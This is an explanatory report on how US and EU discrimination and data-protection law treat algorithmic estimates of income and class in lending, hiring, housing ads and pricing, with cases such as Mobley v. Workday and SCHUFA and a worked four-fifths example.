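Suppose Upstart's model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, though its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 81, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score lies within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Because both make predictions for the same people, this comparison might show with confidence that the fairer model is half a point worse, even though the exact performance of each is uncertain. Upstart would then reject the fairer model.

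Both calculations can be right. Upstart's method is better at detecting whether a difference exists, but the monitor, Relman Colfax, was asking whether it was large enough to matter. Upstart argued that it needed the most accurate predictions possible because its lenders and investors depend on them. Relman Colfax replied that some other lenders accept larger losses of accuracy, and that fairer models would rarely be adopted if they had to match the original model's accuracy exactly.

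Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations but not this one. In the monitor's tests, the alternative model was almost as good as the original at predicting who would default. It performed measurably worse when it also had to predict early repayment, which affects how much interest investors earn.

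## What discrimination and data protection law covers

An American employer can usually reject an applicant for seeming working-class without breaking federal law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate laws cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. None of these laws lists income, education or class background. An applicant rejected because of an estimate of their status therefore has to show that the decision discriminated on one of the listed grounds, so a poor white man of 30 may have no claim.

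European data protection law gives people rights over estimates about them regardless of which group they belong to.

### Laws that mention money or class

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate against people because some or all of their income comes from public assistance. A lender can still refuse someone who earns too little. If it estimates from browsing records that a person earns $18,000, the rule doesn't stop the lender from using that estimate. But if its model lowers people's scores for visiting a benefits website, the lender may be penalizing them for the source of their income.

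In many states, landlords may not turn away tenants because they pay with a housing voucher.

Some other places protect status more directly. Quebec's human rights charter bans discrimination based on "social condition". France forbids employers to discriminate against people because of where they live or because of economic vulnerability that is apparent or known to the employer. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination based on social origin or property, but it mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law. The EU directives behind national rules on job discrimination cover neither social origin nor property.

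### How a disparate-impact claim works

An employer that uses socioeconomic status as a pretext for excluding a racial group is discriminating intentionally, which is illegal. Disparate-impact claims cover cases where no one can show that intent.

The doctrine began with a requirement about education. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department describes the three steps of a claim in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

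1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, sex or another listed ground.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

The first step is hard when software combines hundreds of variables. Title VII helps a little, because an applicant can challenge the whole process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Employers can defend against age claims more easily, since they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

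### The four-fifths guideline

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step in 1978, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally treat a disparity as evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. These invented cases show why the ratio isn't enough:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Problem |
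|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Chance could easily explain the difference |
| Large employer | 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 | Chance cannot explain it, and it costs group B 1,000 jobs |
| Easy test | 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Group B fails five times as often |

The guidelines allow for the first two problems. Agencies may discount a low ratio that is based on small numbers, and may act on a higher ratio if the difference is statistically and practically significant. Courts are not bound by the ratio and often rely on significance tests.

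Small disparities can also accumulate. If a résumé screener, a video test and an interview each have a ratio of 0.85, the ratio for the whole process is about 0.61, even though the screener would pass if audited alone.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine violates equal treatment because it pushes organizations to rebalance outcomes by race. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order also pressed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing orders based on the doctrine.

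An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. But several federal agencies no longer pursue disparate impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission stopped in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It said that employers need only show that a practice is rational and serves a valid business purpose, and that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.

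Former EEOC leaders disagree. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible, and that the Justice Department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The department's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, so the law a judge applies may differ considerably from the law the EEOC enforces.

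Federal agencies are moving to drop the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office removed them from its own hiring rules effective July 31, 2026, with limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescission would remove the EEOC's official four-fifths test but leave the three steps in Title VII unchanged.

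### Credit after the change to Regulation B

Lending changed more, because ECOA doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. The doctrine rested on Regulation B, which implements the act, and on congressional reports from the 1970s. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the doctrine from the regulation. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws. The Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

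The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Under it, a lender whose income estimates lead it to refuse Black applicants more often does not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) unless it treats people differently because of race. Deliberately choosing a variable as a stand-in for race is still illegal.

Disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. A bank may therefore face a claim over a model it uses for home loans but not over the same model used for car loans. On October 29, 2026, two community organizations sued to overturn the new rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

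Some states are trying to make up for the federal retreat from fair-lending enforcement. California's legislature passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

### Mobley v. Workday

A major American case on hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

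One Workday tool compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "fair" or "low". Workday argues that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. The court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She reasoned that the applicants all share the question of whether the tools have a disparate impact on older people, even if their qualifications differ. She later ruled that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's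 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

A ruling of June 22, 2026 bears more directly on inference, because the judge allowed one applicant to add an allegation that screening tools can detect illness from indirect signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The judge did not decide whether the allegation was true. A similar argument could apply to a tool that infers race from a résumé, but not to one that infers only class, because class isn't a listed ground.

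More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these applicants. It also says they reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

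That comparison weakens the idea that a rejection through Workday is evidence that its AI was responsible. But because most job applications fail, the comparison doesn't show whether the AI rejects older people more often. That would require rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data obtained for the case doesn't contain ages. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

### The Facebook housing settlement

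In 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights groups and stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. These changes did not affect the system that chooses which users see each ad, and that system can produce a lopsided audience even when the advertiser targets everyone.

The Justice Department challenged that system under the Fair Housing Act. In the June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers, to pay the maximum penalty of $115,054, and to build the system for reducing skew in ad delivery. The final targets applied to housing ads shown more than 300 times. For 91.7% of these ads, the sex makeup of the people who saw the ad could differ by at most 10% from that of the people eligible to see it. The same limit applied to estimated race for 81% of the ads.

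The settlement set targets for balance by sex and race but not by income, so an apartment ad could meet both targets while reaching few poor people.

### State and city laws on hiring and pricing

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Employers must publish selection or scoring ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover class. Violations can cost up to $1,500 per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Enforcement has been weak. The city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

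Other states regulate the result of using such tools:

- Illinois has, since January 2026, banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups.
- California's employment rules have covered automated systems explicitly since October 2025, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias.
- Connecticut has, since October 2026, prevented employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.

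Since November 2025, New York State has generally required companies that use personal data to set an individual's price to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000. The notice doesn't identify the data used or show whether the price is higher than other people's, so shoppers can't tell whether an income estimate played a part. EU law has required a similar notice since 2022.

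California's privacy law also treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, so residents can ask many companies to reveal these estimates. From January 2027, the state will require companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about jobs, credit or housing with little human involvement to give notice and explain the decision on request.

### When an inference is personal or sensitive data in the EU

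The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. An income estimate attached to a customer's account is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. A neighborhood's median income becomes personal data only when a company assigns it to a resident.

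People can ask to see such estimates and can stop companies from profiling them for direct marketing. Getting compensation is harder. Austria's postal company used demographic data to guess which political parties people might support, and one man sued because the guess offended him. The Court ruled in 2023 that to be compensated, people must show that a violation of the rules caused them damage, though the damage doesn't have to be serious.

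Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Income, education and class are not on the list. But the Court has interpreted the list broadly in three cases:

- In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their partners' names online. A name can reveal sexual orientation by deduction, so the Court treated it as sensitive.
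- In 2023 it ruled that data about visits to websites on sensitive subjects can count, whether or not the conclusion about the visitor is correct and whether or not the company wanted to draw it.
- In 2024 it ruled that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer might be buying them for someone else.

A model that estimates income from browsing records may therefore process sensitive data even if the estimate is not sensitive. It is less clear whether the estimate counts as sensitive when it is correlated with ethnicity. The Court has not said how strong the link must be, but if any correlation were enough, almost all data would be sensitive.

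### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

The GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, a law allows it or a contract requires it, but they must provide safeguards such as human review.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only calculates scores and that banks make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores résumés for employers, an issue similar to the dispute about Workday's role.

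In February 2025 the Court decided the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

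The EU's revised consumer credit law, which applies from November 2026, also bars lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess whether someone can repay a consumer loan. This rules out a model based on Facebook likes, but not necessarily one based on a customer's device or email provider.

### Proxies and the AI Act

European discrimination law has a version of disparate impact called indirect discrimination. In a Bulgarian case from 2015, an electricity company had placed its meters six or seven meters high in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them, and below two meters elsewhere. The Court of Justice ruled that a policy based on neighborhood could amount to ethnic discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain because she suffered from it too. A neighborhood's income could also be a proxy for ethnicity.

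The AI Act adds duties for the companies that make and use AI systems. It classifies systems for recruiting, targeting job ads, filtering applications and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, but not ordinary retail pricing or most advertising. Makers of high-risk systems must examine training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

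Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their "specific social or economic situation" to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a system that finds desperate borrowers and pushes them into loans they can't repay, but it probably doesn't cover one that only shows poorer people fewer job ads.

### A screener that marks down little-known colleges

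Suppose an employer's résumé screener advances 50% of applicants from well-known colleges and 25% of those from little-known ones. Suppose also that 20% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants went to little-known colleges.

white applicants advanced = 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 25% = 45%

Black applicants advanced = 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 25% = 40%

The ratio is 0.89, so the screener passes the four-fifths test even though it halves the chances of anyone from a little-known college. Chance could easily explain the five-point difference with 200 applicants from each group, but almost certainly not with 2,000 from each, and a Black applicant might then be able to establish a disparity in court. If the screener rejected everyone from little-known colleges, the rates would be 40% and 30%, and the ratio of 0.75 would fail the test.

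The employer would then have to justify the penalty. Under the former EEOC leaders' reading of Title VII, the employer would need evidence that the college matters for this job, much as Duke Power needed evidence for its diploma requirement. Under the Justice Department's reading, a plausible reason would probably be enough. Even if the employer succeeded, the applicant could propose a skills test that identifies equally good workers with less disparity.

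A white applicant from a poor family who attended the same college would have no such race claim, even though the screener treated both applicants the same way. New York City's audit would not detect the problem either, because it doesn't compare people by class or college.

In the EU, both applicants could ask for the data held about them. If the employer relied heavily on the score, they could also ask for an explanation and a human review. Neither would need to prove that the screener disadvantaged a protected group. But the explanation might only confirm that the screener lowered the score because of the college, which the GDPR does not clearly forbid. To challenge the lower score as discrimination, they would need a protected ground, such as ethnicity or, in France, economic vulnerability.

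### Whether to restrict the inference itself

The argument for stronger rules is that most current law applies only after a harmful decision, which people often don't know about. Someone who is never shown a job ad, for example, has nothing to appeal. Estimates of individual income are also often wrong, and people can't correct estimates they haven't seen. Lawmakers could require companies to disclose estimates of status, show that they are accurate enough for their purpose, and accept a payslip instead. They could also make class a protected ground, which would help poor white applicants but would force courts to decide when employers may consider education.

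The main objection to restricting these estimates is that they can also help people. The German furniture shop's method could help lenders give credit to people without a credit score, and phone records helped Togo direct cash aid to poor people. A ban on estimating status would have blocked both uses, and a strict consent rule might exclude the people who are hardest to reach.

The Justice Department raises a different objection, that liability for unequal results encourages employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven, which lost in the Supreme Court in 2009 after discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The CFPB applied similar reasoning to special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing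 Fair Lending Regulations*.

These objections are weaker when help is based on income. Because low income isn't a protected ground, a lender can generally offer better terms to poorer applicants without a special exemption. ECOA also allows some credit programs for economically disadvantaged people, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

Lawmakers could therefore regulate each use separately, with strict rules for refusing people or charging them more, and looser rules for outreach and aid. This would protect programs like Togo's but would be hard to enforce against data brokers. A list of low-income households is useful both to a charity offering food and to a company selling expensive loans, so the rules would have to cover what buyers do with the list as well as how the broker made it.
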